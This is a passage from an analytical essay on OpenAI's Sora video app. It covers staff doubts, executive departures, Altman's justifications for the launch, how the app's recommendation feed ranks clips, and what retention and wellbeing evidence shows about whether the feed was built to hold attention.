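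An employee could enjoy making videos of a colleague during the trial and still think that OpenAI should not run a social network. These doubts come closer to the outside critics' complaint than anything Hallman or Barak wrote in public, because staff were asking whether OpenAI should be in this business at all, as well as whether it had built the app safely.

Concern that OpenAI was becoming too much like Meta predated the Sora app. According to Parekh's extracts, an employee-led task force circulated a survey on the question at the beginning of 2025, and later widened it to cover big technology companies. In 2024, Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive who was then OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote a memo about getting ChatGPT to a billion weekly users and making it something people use every day, like a toothbrush. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the executives who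 disliked the memo. A former employee said they wanted OpenAI to attract users by building a good product, and thought it was wrong to make user numbers the goal.

Sora gave employees a vivid example of a change that some of them already disliked. It is much less clear whether the people from Meta caused that change. OpenAI was growing quickly and wanted people who had run very large consumer products, many of whom had worked at Meta. It may have hired them because it had already decided to become a large consumer company. The pressure also came from more than one group. Some employees argued for advertising after focus groups showed that users already assumed ChatGPT carried it. Others objected to what The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* called "engagement farming", such as ChatGPT often ending an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next.

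### How much weight the statements can bear

The statements above come from at most fifteen people, several of whom had already left OpenAI, which employed about 3,000 people. The Information's sources said "some employees" had doubts about Sora, which could mean a dozen or several hundred. These accounts are not enough to estimate what share of the staff opposed the app.

The people who spoke were not typical either. Employees with no strong opinion have little reason to post one, and those with strong objections have good reasons to keep quiet, since managers and colleagues will read the post and the employees may own shares that lose value if the company does badly. Public posts from current staff will therefore tend to be milder than what people say in private, and the sharper doubts that The Information found on Slack fit this pattern. This also makes Barak's public caution stronger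 evidence than similar public praise, because praising one's employer in launch week carries no risk.

Anonymous sources can speak more frankly, but people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. Former employees have less to fear from a manager, although two who spoke to NPR were not authorised to do so publicly. Former employees may also have known little about how OpenAI made this decision. The positive feedback WIRED reported probably came from more people than all these interviews and posts, but those employees had used the app for only a few days.

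The app seems to have divided opinion inside OpenAI and left many people there with mixed views. The evidence is too limited to conclude that the company's researchers opposed it.

### The predicted wave of resignations

Resignations would be better evidence than posts, because quitting is a bigger sacrifice than posting. When Sora launched, Matt Parlmer, a commentator on X, wrote that he would not be surprised by "a big wave of OpenAI departures in the next month or two". He reasoned that people who had joined to cure cancer would not want to work on a slop machine once they were rich enough to leave. Many had just become that rich. Platformer reported that staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares in a sale OpenAI completed the same week. Another user replied that Parlmer underestimated how far people will adjust their beliefs to fit their situation.

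Several senior people did leave over the following months, but the reasons reported for their departures did not include the app. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees, described three cases:

- **Tom Cunningham**, an economist, left in 2025. He suggested that OpenAI's economic research was moving away from impartial work and towards work that promoted the company.
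- **Jerry Tworek**, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data, and people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and compute.
- **Andrea Vallone**, who led research on model policy, joined the rival company Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" task, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

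Tworek's complaint resembles the critics' charge that products were crowding out research, but he was talking about ChatGPT, not Sora. The Irish Times reported that the teams working on Sora and the image generator DALL-E themselves felt neglected, because OpenAI considered their projects less relevant to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that long-term research was losing out and said it still received most of the company's compute.

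The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted at least twelve senior departures in 2025, but that count includes the nine months before the Sora app launched. The reasons it gave for departures over a longer period included a contract with the US Defense Department and a shift from ambitious research to routine improvements in ChatGPT. Some researchers had gone to Meta, which has its own AI video feed, so they are unlikely to have left in protest against such feeds.

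Researchers were also joining OpenAI. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were moving there from Thinking Machines, the startup Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Zoph had previously been a vice-president of research at OpenAI. Their arrival doesn't show that they approved of Sora, but the app had not made OpenAI unattractive to well-known researchers with other options.

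The wave of departures Parlmer predicted does not seem to have happened, at least among senior staff. Junior employees may have left over the app without telling a reporter, and for others it may have been one of several reasons. One explanation for the lack of a wave is that most researchers never had to work on Sora. Someone in Hallman's position could dislike the app and keep training language models.

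The departure most closely connected with Sora came after OpenAI had decided to close it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving. In a farewell note quoted by The Verge (2026), he thanked Altman and other leaders for letting his team pursue ideas outside the company's main plan. He also warned that it is tempting to concentrate on the most important thing, and that a research lab needs variety to thrive in the long run. Weil, who had been running OpenAI for Science, announced his exit the same day. His group had just released a model for drug discovery, and OpenAI was dividing the group among its other research teams.

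## How Altman and OpenAI justified the app

On 2 October 2025, two days after the launch, Altman replied on X to the post that mocked him about curing cancer. He wrote that OpenAI does "mostly need the capital" to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He added that it was nice to show people new technology, "make them smile", and "hopefully make some money" towards the cost of compute. Platformer reported the reply the same day, including its last line, "Reality is nuanced when it comes to optimal trajectories for a company."

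Altman explained what most of the capital was for and gave two reasons for releasing products, and only then added that they would "hopefully" make money. He did not write that OpenAI had built Sora to pay for research. His claim about research effort was also narrower than it may sound, because it doesn't cover the engineers who build apps or the chips that generate users' clips. In interviews that autumn, he and the Sora team expanded on the argument about money and added others that do not depend on it.

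### Paying for research

OpenAI later set out the general funding argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. More compute allows better research, which produces better models and products. More people then use the products, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute. By the company's figures, its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue rose tenfold. This parallel growth does not show that every product helps, since one that earns less than its chips cost would slow the cycle.

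OpenAI needed the money. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centres, more than a hundred times its reported annual revenue of about $13 billion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Ben Thompson asked who would pay for the deals. Altman said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover them, with some help from financing in the meantime.

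OpenAI held DevDay, its developer conference, on 6 October, six days after the Sora launch. Altman told reporters there that the company was in a phase of "investment and growth", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025*, and paraphrased Walt Disney's remark about making money in order to make more movies. Business Chief's *How Is OpenAI's CEO Leading Enterprise With New Alliances?* quotes him as saying that profitability was "not in my top 10 concerns", though he said OpenAI would someday have to be very profitable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that asking how much compute you want is a bit like asking how large a workforce you want, since you can always do more with more.

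These remarks were about OpenAI as a whole, and one of them complicates the case for Sora. Altman also said that OpenAI could not earn the revenue it wanted because it lacked the compute to offer its services at the necessary scale. If so, making free clips used chips that could have served paying customers, and Sora had to do more than cover its costs. In a hypothetical case, an hour on a chip costs $2 and earns $3 making clips or $5 running ChatGPT. Sora makes a profit of $1, but OpenAI has $2 less for research than if it had used the chip for ChatGPT. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, using it for Sora leaves OpenAI $3 better off, since it has to pay for the chip anyway.

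Altman responded to the worry about compute by saying that OpenAI would not devote a large share of it to Sora. He said this in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview with partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, suggested that the amount would still be large in absolute terms. Altman also said that when chips are scarce, OpenAI almost always gives them to research ahead of products, though it sometimes moves chips away from research for a while when a new feature goes viral. Sora had just gone viral, so this exception may have applied that month.

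OpenAI's plans for charging users were also limited. In its launch post, the company said its only current plan was to eventually let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute, which sounds more like a way to ration compute than a business model. Soon afterwards, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that OpenAI would have to "somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more clips than expected, often for tiny audiences. He told Thompson that so many people were making memes to send to three friends that "there is no ad model that can support the cost", and that some users would have to pay for what they generated.

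The funding argument is stronger if Sora was a bet. Altman told Thompson that his years as a startup investor had taught him how to allocate money when a few successes can be enormous, and that OpenAI was in some sense betting on a series of internal startups, "like the Sora thing". An investor can lose money on most bets and still do very well, so Sora needed only a reasonable chance of becoming a very large success. But Altman also said that OpenAI turns down dozens of product ideas it would like to pursue, so Sora had to be a better bet than the ideas it displaced.

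This argument doesn't require an endless feed. OpenAI could charge for clips through a website or, as it planned to do anyway, sell access to outside developers. The feed would help fund research only if it led people to make and pay for more clips, or if OpenAI sold advertising in it.

### The ChatGPT precedent

In the same reply on X, Altman recalled that people had asked similar questions about ChatGPT in 2022. According to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, they wanted to know why anyone needed it and where the AGI was. In the a16z interview, Altman said that many people had thought ChatGPT had little to do with AGI, but that it had helped OpenAI build better models and understand how people wanted to use them. He added that people who had said AGI wasn't happening, or that they didn't care, began to take it seriously because of ChatGPT.

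Altman's example of ChatGPT is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a consumer product can't serve the mission. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, which few of the people who doubted it in 2022 would have predicted. But it is one example, and Altman chose it knowing how it had turned out. People who doubted ChatGPT plugins, the first attempt to bring other companies' services into ChatGPT, were right. When Thompson asked about these earlier attempts, Altman said of the plugins, "that didn't work".

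The doubts about Sora also differed from earlier doubts about chatbots. Hardly anyone had used a general-purpose chatbot in 2022, so people who asked what it was for may not have found a use for it yet. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used short-video feeds, and many of Sora's critics objected to these feeds because they knew them well. Altman could reasonably hope that users would find new uses for the app, but that would not reassure people who already disliked what such feeds do.

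ChatGPT had no feed of other people's conversations, so it is mostly a precedent for putting a new model into a simple product and seeing what people do with it. For the comparison to hold, Sora would have to benefit OpenAI's research much as ChatGPT did, or become useful to a similar number of people.

### How a video model could learn physics

OpenAI's scientific case rests on world simulation, specifically the claim that a model can learn how objects behave just by learning to predict video. Bill Peebles, then head of the Sora team, explained the method in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital interview with three of the people behind Sora.

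OpenAI trains the model by adding a lot of random noise to a video and having a neural network predict the noise. A network that can do this can also recover the original video. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text. It divides the clip into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the network works on the whole clip at once instead of one frame after another. Peebles credited this with giving the model object permanence, so a player who runs behind a teammate comes out on the other side as the same player.

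The launch post's example of a missed basketball shot shows how this could teach a model some physics. Suppose a training video shows a ball hitting the backboard, and noise hides most of its path afterwards. The network can estimate that path from the ball's speed and direction before the impact and the position of the board. It isn't given rules for how balls bounce, but in real footage they come off backboards at fairly predictable angles and never jump sideways into the hoop. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, which pushes its predictions towards this pattern. With enough varied footage, the same process could teach it something about gravity, or about how a paddleboard tips when someone does a backflip on it.

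When a user asks for a video of a player taking a free throw, the request suggests that the ball goes in, but what the model has learned about how balls move may imply a miss. According to Peebles, Sora 2 usually follows the physics when the two conflict. He distinguished the model's failures, such as a ball that teleports, from those of the person in the video, such as a missed shot. The difference matters for robotics, because a robot that practised in a simulation where every grasp succeeded would learn nothing about dropping things.

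The method has limits, because a network can predict ordinary footage with little error by using rules of thumb that fail in unusual situations. Peebles acknowledged that Sora 2 was far from being a scientific instrument. He thought video models needed at least one more leap in quality before anyone could run experiments inside them, although he could imagine biologists eventually doing without a laboratory. He also expected video to be a poor way to learn about things that cameras can't record, such as quantum mechanics.

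Peebles, the head of the project, also said that the team sometimes chose training data to make the model fun. People love generating anime, for example, but a flying cartoon dragon probably doesn't help the model learn much about aerodynamics. He thought it an open question whether simplified drawings might make learning easier in other ways. Still, in this small case, the aim of entertaining users conflicted with the aim of simulating the world.

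Altman told a16z that Sora does not look relevant to AGI "on the surface", but he bet that great world models would prove much more important to AGI than people think. This is hard to reconcile with his Slack message to OpenAI staff that Sora did not necessarily advance the goal of superintelligence, unless he meant the model in one case and the app in the other. In April 2026, after OpenAI had given up video generation, Brockman said that text models were going to get to AGI, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. If he is right, world models could still be valuable for robotics, but OpenAI would need them less to reach AGI.

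Even if Altman's bet was good, it mainly justifies the research that produced Sora 2. The model had learned how a ball bounces before anyone outside OpenAI used the app. To justify the app as research, OpenAI would need to show that what users made or liked there improved later simulators.

### Giving society time to adapt

OpenAI also defended the launch as iterative deployment. Altman told a16z that the world would very soon have to deal with video models that can "deepfake anyone", and that people needed to understand where the technology was going because video affects them more strongly than text. He said that society and technology have to develop together and that "you can't just drop the thing at the end."

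Peebles agreed in the Sequoia Capital interview. He expected people eventually to have digital copies of themselves that would meet other people's copies inside Sora, do office work there and report back. He wanted society to start settling "the rules of the road" while the technology was still at the stage of funny clips.

This argument has some merit. Someone who has spent a few minutes making a convincing video of themselves doing something they never did has learned more about fakes than a newspaper warning could teach them, and may be slower to believe the next clip of a politician. Companies also learn from releasing a product. Altman told Thompson that OpenAI had talked to many owners of film and game characters before the launch, but they turned out to feel very differently about video than about still images. In his first update, Altman said that with a product out "we can do more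 than just theorize", and promised the owners more control over how users could portray their characters, including the option to refuse entirely.

Some rights holders bore the consequences of that lesson without having agreed to take part, because users had already put their characters into videos. Altman said that more of the rights holders who contacted him worried about their characters appearing too little than objected to them appearing at all, but he admitted that this was a biased sample.

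Whether early release benefited the public depends on whether it made people warier of fakes faster than it helped others make and spread them, and on how soon similar tools would have arrived without OpenAI. If rivals were only a few months behind, the early release did little harm and may have been a useful warning. If OpenAI's launch pushed rivals to move faster, the company was partly causing the problem it wanted society to prepare for.

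The cameo feature makes this argument plausible, and the feed supports it less. Everything in the Sora app was AI-generated, and everyone using it knew that. Thompson liked this about both Sora and Meta's Vibes, because on other platforms he had to keep working out whether what he was watching was real. Not having to do this makes the feed more relaxing, but it also means users get no practice in telling real videos from AI-generated ones.

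### Fun and creativity

Altman told a16z that AI can't all be about making people "ruthlessly efficient" and solving all our problems, and that there has to be some "fun and joy and delight along the way". He was disputing critics, who tended to assume that AI serves humanity by curing diseases and teaching children. Since the Charter doesn't define benefit, and most people value entertainment as well as cures, it is hard to see why enjoyment shouldn't count.

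Altman emphasized creativity more than amusement. In *Sora 2*, an essay he published on launch day, he compared the app to a "ChatGPT for creativity" and wrote that people are "natural-born creators" and that making things is an important part of their satisfaction. In the Stratechery interview, he said that there is huge unmet demand for creative expression and that people respond whenever a tool helps them turn an idea into a result more quickly.

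Early use of the app seemed to support his view. By an old rule of thumb, 90% of people on an online platform only consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. Altman told Thompson that in Sora's first few days "30-something percent" of active users were active creators. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, told Sequoia Capital that nearly everyone who got into the app made a video on the first day, and that people who came back made something about 70% of the time. He said about 30% posted to the feed, which may be closer to what Altman was counting.

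These numbers are impressive even after allowing for novelty, free access and the enthusiasm of people who sought invitations, but they are less clearly evidence of a creative awakening. Typing a sentence takes far less effort than filming and editing a video, so one would expect more people to do it, and they may also get less satisfaction from it. Altman's argument holds only if people still valued what they had made after the surprise wore off.

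Thomas Dimson, a Sora engineering lead who had earlier worked on Instagram's ranking system, wanted a feed so that people would see something funny and immediately make their own version. Sahai said he didn't think the Sora team would have launched a feed of AI videos without a human element, which cameos supplied. Altman thought people mostly like to create for an audience. But he was surprised that people were making memes of their friends and sending them to group chats, which they could have done without a feed.

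In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from earlier in 2025, Altman called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because their algorithms use people's short-term preferences to override their long-term ones. By that standard, people's enjoyment of scrolling through Sora would not show that it was good for them. OpenAI promised to protect users' wellbeing, so this part of its defence depends on whether Sora's feed worked differently.

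### Ben Thompson's change of mind

The most enthusiastic case for the app came from outside OpenAI. Thompson had at first judged Sora by the 90/9/1 rule. He thought YouTube was making AI tools for the 1% who create, while OpenAI was serving the 9% and Meta the 90%. He makes things for a living and wants to relax when he picks up his phone, so he preferred Vibes and found the Sora app a "parlor trick".

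A week later he announced a "complete 180" in his Stratechery essay. The app charts had shown that far more people wanted Sora than Vibes, and fans told him they spent hours making clips as well as watching them. He concluded that the 90/9/1 rule might partly reflect how hard it used to be to create anything.

Thompson placed this in a longer history of how ideas spread. An idea has to pass through several stages to reach other people: someone has it, gives it a form, copies it, distributes it, and someone else takes it in. Writing meant that the audience no longer had to be present. Printing made copying cheap, and the internet made distribution cheap. Turning an idea into a finished thing was still difficult, but AI was now removing that difficulty too. He thought Sora might be "the single most exciting manifestation of AI yet", and said he was in no position to begrudge others a creative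 outlet when he already had one.

Thompson also saw a business opening for an app based on friends, because Instagram, which once showed people what their friends posted, now fills its feed with whatever is most likely to hold each user's attention. Friends had rarely posted enough interesting material to fill a feed, but he thought Sora could fix this by making them funnier. Since a network of friends is much harder for a rival to move than a video tool is to copy, Thompson's argument gives OpenAI a better reason to build a social app than anything in Altman's reply on X.

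Sora would succeed as a business only if groups of friends kept using it after the first few weeks and paid enough to cover the cost of their clips. Thompson acknowledged that the technology was "very expensive" compared with the videos that Instagram gets from its users for free. He had changed his mind based on a single week of App Store charts.

Thompson admired the tool but recognized the drawbacks of feeds. He wrote that he doesn't feel particularly great after watching Instagram's short videos for longer than he had planned, and that Meta can increase its advertising revenue simply by showing people more of them. In their interview, Altman told him social products had all drifted into entertainment because "the economic incentives of the world" pulled them there. Thompson answered that a company starting from scratch has a long way to go before it needs to worry about that.

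## Whether the feed was built to hold attention

Newton-Rex called the Sora app "designed for addiction", while OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". Nobody outside the company could inspect the ranking software to check either claim, but OpenAI published an outline of how the feed worked, members of the Sora team discussed it in interviews, and outside firms estimated how long users stayed.

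### How a feed chooses the next clip

By Rohan Sahai's estimate in the Sequoia Capital interview, Sora users were generating almost seven million clips a day, far more than anyone could watch. A recommender, the software that fills a feed, typically narrows them down in four steps:

1. **Candidates.** It picks out perhaps a few hundred clips that the user might like, such as recent posts by friends.
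2. **Signals.** It looks up data about each clip, the person who made it and the user, such as how many likes the clip has and whether the user follows its maker.
3. **Predictions.** A model trained on past behaviour estimates what the user would do on seeing the clip, such as how many seconds they would watch and how likely they are to remix it.
4. **Scores.** It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the clips with the highest totals first.

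Engineers set the ranking weights, which largely decide what sort of feed people get. A company can use someone's viewing history to predict what they will remix, so a feed that collects data on views isn't necessarily designed to increase them.

Software can only record actions, so a company that wants to reward creativity has to choose an action to represent it. Remixes are a sensible choice, but someone who puts their own face into a popular clip adds as much to the remix count as someone who spends an evening on a new idea.

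Thomas Dimson of the Sora team was thinking mostly of memes when he talked about inspiration. He told Sequoia Capital that one favourite, which put a person in action-figure packaging, had thousands of remixes. Ranking by predicted remixes will favour clips like this, which work as templates. People who use a template do make something, but what they make is far from the great improvement in art and entertainment that Altman thought possible in his launch essay.

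### When remixes outweigh watching

Suppose the software is choosing between a clip of a dragon flying through an ice canyon and one of the user's friend arguing with a cat in court. It scores each clip by giving one point per predicted second of viewing, then adding the predicted chance of a remix multiplied by a weight. All the numbers are invented.

| | Dragon | Friend and cat |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |
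| Predicted chance of a remix | 1% | 6% |
| Score if the remix weight is 10 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Score if the remix weight is 100 | 10 | 11 |

The dragon clip ranks first at the lower weight because people will watch it for longer, but the higher weight puts the friend clip first. The two clips tie at a weight of 80, so an engineer could reverse their order by changing one number, and users would have no way of knowing.

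OpenAI said it favoured creation, which amounts to saying it chose something like the higher weight. It did not publish the actual weights.

Even if OpenAI told the truth about its ranking and the feed gave no points for viewing, people could still find the app hard to stop using. Someone who posts a remix has a reason to come back and see who liked it, and someone waiting a few minutes for a clip to generate can scroll in the meantime. The clips themselves may also be absorbing. Fortune (2025) quoted Jose Marichal, a political scientist who studies AI, as saying that they draw people in because they are "kind of implausible, but they're realistic looking".

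### What OpenAI promised at launch

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that concerns about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" were "top of mind". (RL is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, such as viewing time.) It made several commitments:

- **Ranking.** The feed would strongly favour people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the user was most likely to take as inspiration for their own.
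- **Control.** Users could tell the recommender in plain language what they wanted to see.
- **Wellbeing.** The app would periodically poll users on their wellbeing and offer them the option to adjust their feed.
- **Teenagers.** By default, there would be a limit on how many clips teenagers could see in the feed each day. Parents could change the scrolling limits, turn off personalisation and manage direct messages.
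- **Money.** OpenAI had no plan for advertising.

The limit on teenagers' viewing was the firmest of these measures because it applied regardless of how the software ranked the clips. Adults had no such limit by default.

The app did try to interrupt adults. Sahai told Sequoia Capital about an article on casinos, which have curving paths and no windows so that gamblers never have to stop and make a decision. The Sora team wanted to do the opposite. After someone had watched a few videos of one kind, the app might suggest that they make one themselves. This is unusual for a video feed, but it encourages people to use the app differently rather than close it.

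OpenAI wrote in its post that it had already developed the plain-language recommender, but Altman wrote in his essay the same day that users would "eventually" be able to describe in detail what they wanted. Mowshowitz's account of the app at launch fits Altman's version better. Users could type what they were in the mood for, which was more than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok offered, and he said he would love to have the feature on Instagram. But the app had no dials or saved settings, and users couldn't see what preferences the software had inferred. Their typed instructions seemed to last only one session.

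Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI would keep developing the feature. Other companies could have offered something similar but had mostly moved the other way. Netflix dropped its star ratings, and TikTok succeeded by studying people's small movements and pauses while largely ignoring what they said they wanted. OpenAI might have differed because it was unusually good at language models, which had only recently made such instructions practical. Mowshowitz hoped this was the explanation but did not expect it to be.

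### Advertising and the example of Instagram

The absence of advertising was the least secure commitment. According to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025), Altman said in an interview that Sora had no ads because it was only ten days old, and he did not object to them in principle. Yet OpenAI had written in its launch post that many problems with other apps come from making money in ways that reward decisions at odds with users' wellbeing. By that reasoning, advertising would have put Sora under the same pressure.

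Dimson had seen this happen while working on ranking at Instagram. He told Sequoia Capital that Instagram used to show posts in chronological order, so anyone who posted constantly was near the top. If *National Geographic* posted twenty times a day and a friend posted one picture of a coffee, the user might never scroll far enough to see the friend's post. Ranking solved this, and in early tests people saw more from those they cared about and posted more themselves.

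Dimson said such systems can "go astray over time". Instagram began showing people more posts from accounts they did not follow, and it was under strong pressure to sell advertising. He said a company in that position has an incentive to encourage "just blind consumption" because that is how it makes money.

Dimson admitted that he sometimes feels he has to defend his work on Instagram, so his account of its early days may be generous. But if he is right, a feed can serve its users well at first and gradually stop, even if no one designed it to be addictive. Sora's ranking in October 2025 would then be a poor guide to what it would have become with a large audience and advertisers to satisfy.

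### The signals, at launch and four months later

OpenAI set out its signals in *The Sora feed philosophy*. It published one version at launch, which Mowshowitz quoted at the time, and another on 3 February 2026. In both, it listed five groups of signals that the ranking might use:

- **Activity on Sora**, including the user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, as well as their general location.
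- **ChatGPT history**, which users could switch off.
- **Engagement with the clip**, including views, likes, comments and remixes.
- **The clip's author**, including their follower count, their other posts and how much engagement those had received.
- **Safety**, meaning whether the clip broke the rules or was inappropriate.

The only new signal that OpenAI listed in February was an instruction to "see less content like this". This was a small improvement, because people often watch things they would rather not be shown again. In a feed that only counts views, watching a video counts as approval, and this button lets the user correct that.

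Apart from the ChatGPT history, most of the signals OpenAI listed would suit any large social network. Mowshowitz thought so too, though he was pleased that OpenAI did not mention tracking exactly how long people spent on each clip. But OpenAI wrote only that the signals "may include" the ones it named, so it did not promise to ignore viewing time. It also did not define a view, which might have required watching for a certain number of seconds.

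The document's principles were also stable. Digital Watch's *How OpenAI designs Sora's recommendation feed for creativity and safety*, which summarises an earlier version, already includes putting creativity ahead of passive consumption and giving users some control. In February OpenAI also listed content it might remove from the feed, including low-quality posts made mainly as "engagement bait".

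Neither list of signals includes users' answers to the wellbeing polls, and OpenAI did not mention the polls in the February document. The answers may have influenced the feed in another way, for instance if staff read them and changed the weights, but OpenAI never publicly described such a process.

### Altman's principles and the six-month test

In his launch essay, Altman wrote that the team felt "some trepidation", and that it was easy to imagine everyone being sucked into an "RL-optimized slop feed". He gave four principles for avoiding this:

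1. **Optimise for long-term satisfaction.** Most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives are better than if they had not used Sora. If they don't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem it would discontinue the service.
2. **Encourage users to control their feed.** They should be able to ask for videos that relax or energise them, or that fit a particular interest.
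3. **Prioritise creation.** Making videos should be easy and rewarding for everyone.
4. **Help users achieve their long-term goals.** Someone who wanted to get fit would see motivating fitness videos, and someone starting a business would learn the skills they needed.

The first principle sets a demanding test, and social media companies rarely say publicly what would make them close a product. Altman then weakened the fourth principle by adding, "if you truly just want to doom scroll and be angry, then ok". He said he didn't want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* argues that this put the responsibility back on users, as every other platform does. Altman's worry about paternalism is reasonable, but the exception is hard to apply because OpenAI can't easily tell from an hour of angry scrolling whether someone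 truly wants to do it or is failing to stop.

Mowshowitz thought the principles sounded great but did not believe OpenAI would follow them. He objected mainly to the first, pointing out that checking whether users are satisfied after six months is different from optimising for their satisfaction. A recommender can only optimise for something if it has a training signal, a measurement that arrives often enough for the software to learn which choices led to good results. Sora's software might learn within seconds whether a user liked a clip. Finding out whether the app had improved that person's life would take six months, and the answer would not show which of several thousand clips had helped. Mowshowitz added that the product would be radically different by then anyway.

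Mowshowitz went too far in suggesting that no useful signal could exist. OpenAI could have asked a sample of users each week whether they were glad of the time they had spent on the app, trained a model to predict their answers from their behaviour, and ranked clips by the predicted answer. The polls it promised could have supplied the data. Weekly answers may not match a user's judgement after six months, since someone may enjoy every week of a habit they later regret, but they would probably be a better guide than likes. OpenAI did not show that it was using any such signal.

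He also doubted that the test would matter, because in his view a company in this position usually runs the survey, buries the results if they are bad and learns not to ask again. He recalled that Elon Musk had talked about maximising "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter, and that the word "unregretted" later disappeared. The promise of significant changes meant little to him, because an app like Sora would change a great deal every six months whatever its users said.

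On the other principles, he did not see how a network for AI videos would help anyone reach their long-term goals. He found OpenAI's promise to favour friends' clips more credible, although he expected people to run out of them quickly. He wrote that if OpenAI managed to build a feed he would want his own children to use, it would have solved an alignment problem that had seemed to him impossible in practice.

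### Whether people created and whether they stayed

The Sora team thought early use showed its approach was working. According to TBPN Digest, Bill Peebles said in the October interview that the app was approaching two million weekly users and that 70% of users were creating content. The 90/9/1 rule would predict that 1% of users create content.

But Peebles's figure may not mean that seven in ten people were regular creators. Sahai used the same number for how often returning users made something, and Altman estimated active creators at only about 30%.

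All these figures come from the app's early period and cover people who were still using it. Mowshowitz expected the novelty to wear off once people found that their videos averaged five views.

Later estimates suggest he was right about the novelty. RCTV reported that 2% of new users were still using the app after seven days and 1% after thirty, citing data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower shared by Olivia Moore of Andreessen Horowitz. Downloads peaked at 3.33 million in November 2025 and fell to 1.13 million in February 2026. RCTV concluded that people open a video generator when they have something particular to make, not to fill spare moments as they do with TikTok.

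Estimates of daily use differ widely. Dailey cites a Similarweb figure of 750,000 daily users in December. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) reports that Moore put the number at three million worldwide in March 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the retention data she had shared. If no month had more downloads than November, Sora had fewer than 17 million from October to February, and 1% of that is about 170,000 people. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. Retention figures often include only people who open an app on exactly the seventh or thirtieth day, so they can miss someone who uses it twice a week, and the daily totals may include people using the website. Three million still looks too high if the retention figures are even roughly correct.

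Those who did use the app spent only 13 minutes a day on it, compared with 90 for TikTok's users, according to an early December estimate by Sensor Tower that Dailey also cited. Thirteen minutes is still not trivial, since it is enough time for up to 78 ten-second clips.

These numbers are evidence against the claim that Sora was addictive for most people who tried it. They are weaker evidence about what OpenAI intended, since a company can try to hold people's attention and fail. They also do not show that OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the retention data would look the same whether people left because the app never trapped them or because they were bored.

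### The missing wellbeing results

OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its wellbeing polls, despite Ryan Lowe's request at launch for data on user satisfaction.

OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026, six days before its first users could have looked back on six months of use. Reece (2026) noted the timing and quoted Altman's test in full, then called the app a distraction that cost too much to run and praised OpenAI for not dragging out the experiment. OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it was short of compute, and it did not say that users were worse off, so the closure does not show that the app failed the test or that Altman kept his word.

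The test would have been hard to carry out fairly in any case. If only a few per cent of users stayed for even a month, a survey of those still using the app after six months would mostly have reached people who loved it. OpenAI would have had to track down those who had left, and most of them would probably have said that Sora made no difference to their lives. Altman's wording required a majority to feel better off, so Sora would have failed if enough people were indifferent.

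Users would also have had to guess how their lives would have gone without the app. OpenAI was limiting invitations in the first weeks, so it could have checked this by choosing at random who got in early. It could then have asked those users and the people still waiting the same questions about their mood, sleep and friendships, but there is no public sign that it did.

### Altman on feeds and his own use of TikTok

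Altman had criticised social media feeds before he launched one. On a podcast in June 2025, he talked about feed algorithms and "the big misalignment of social media" (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*). He made the same criticism that month in *The Gentle Singularity*. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that people's digital wellbeing, including children's, would need attention (Fortune, 2025). He therefore understood the danger when he approved the app. His critics can hold that against him, but it also makes it more likely that he meant his promises about the feed.

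In a July 2026 interview on the podcast *Relentless*, Altman said, "I made myself get addicted to TikTok." He wanted to learn about the app while OpenAI was building Sora, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). He had planned to watch for about ten minutes before bed, but one night he watched for an hour, and one Saturday afternoon he lay on the sofa and watched for about three, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI奥特曼自曝沉迷短视频* (2026). He knew that it was bad for him but still found it gratifying. He cut back to between five and ten minutes a night for a while, then deleted the app.

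Altman's three hours of scrolling that Saturday would have scored very well under a recommender that rewarded viewing time, but he would presumably have given a poor rating in a wellbeing poll the next morning. His experience is a good argument for the polls that OpenAI promised. It is also a problem for the exception in his fourth principle, because during those hours he looked exactly like someone who truly wanted to scroll.

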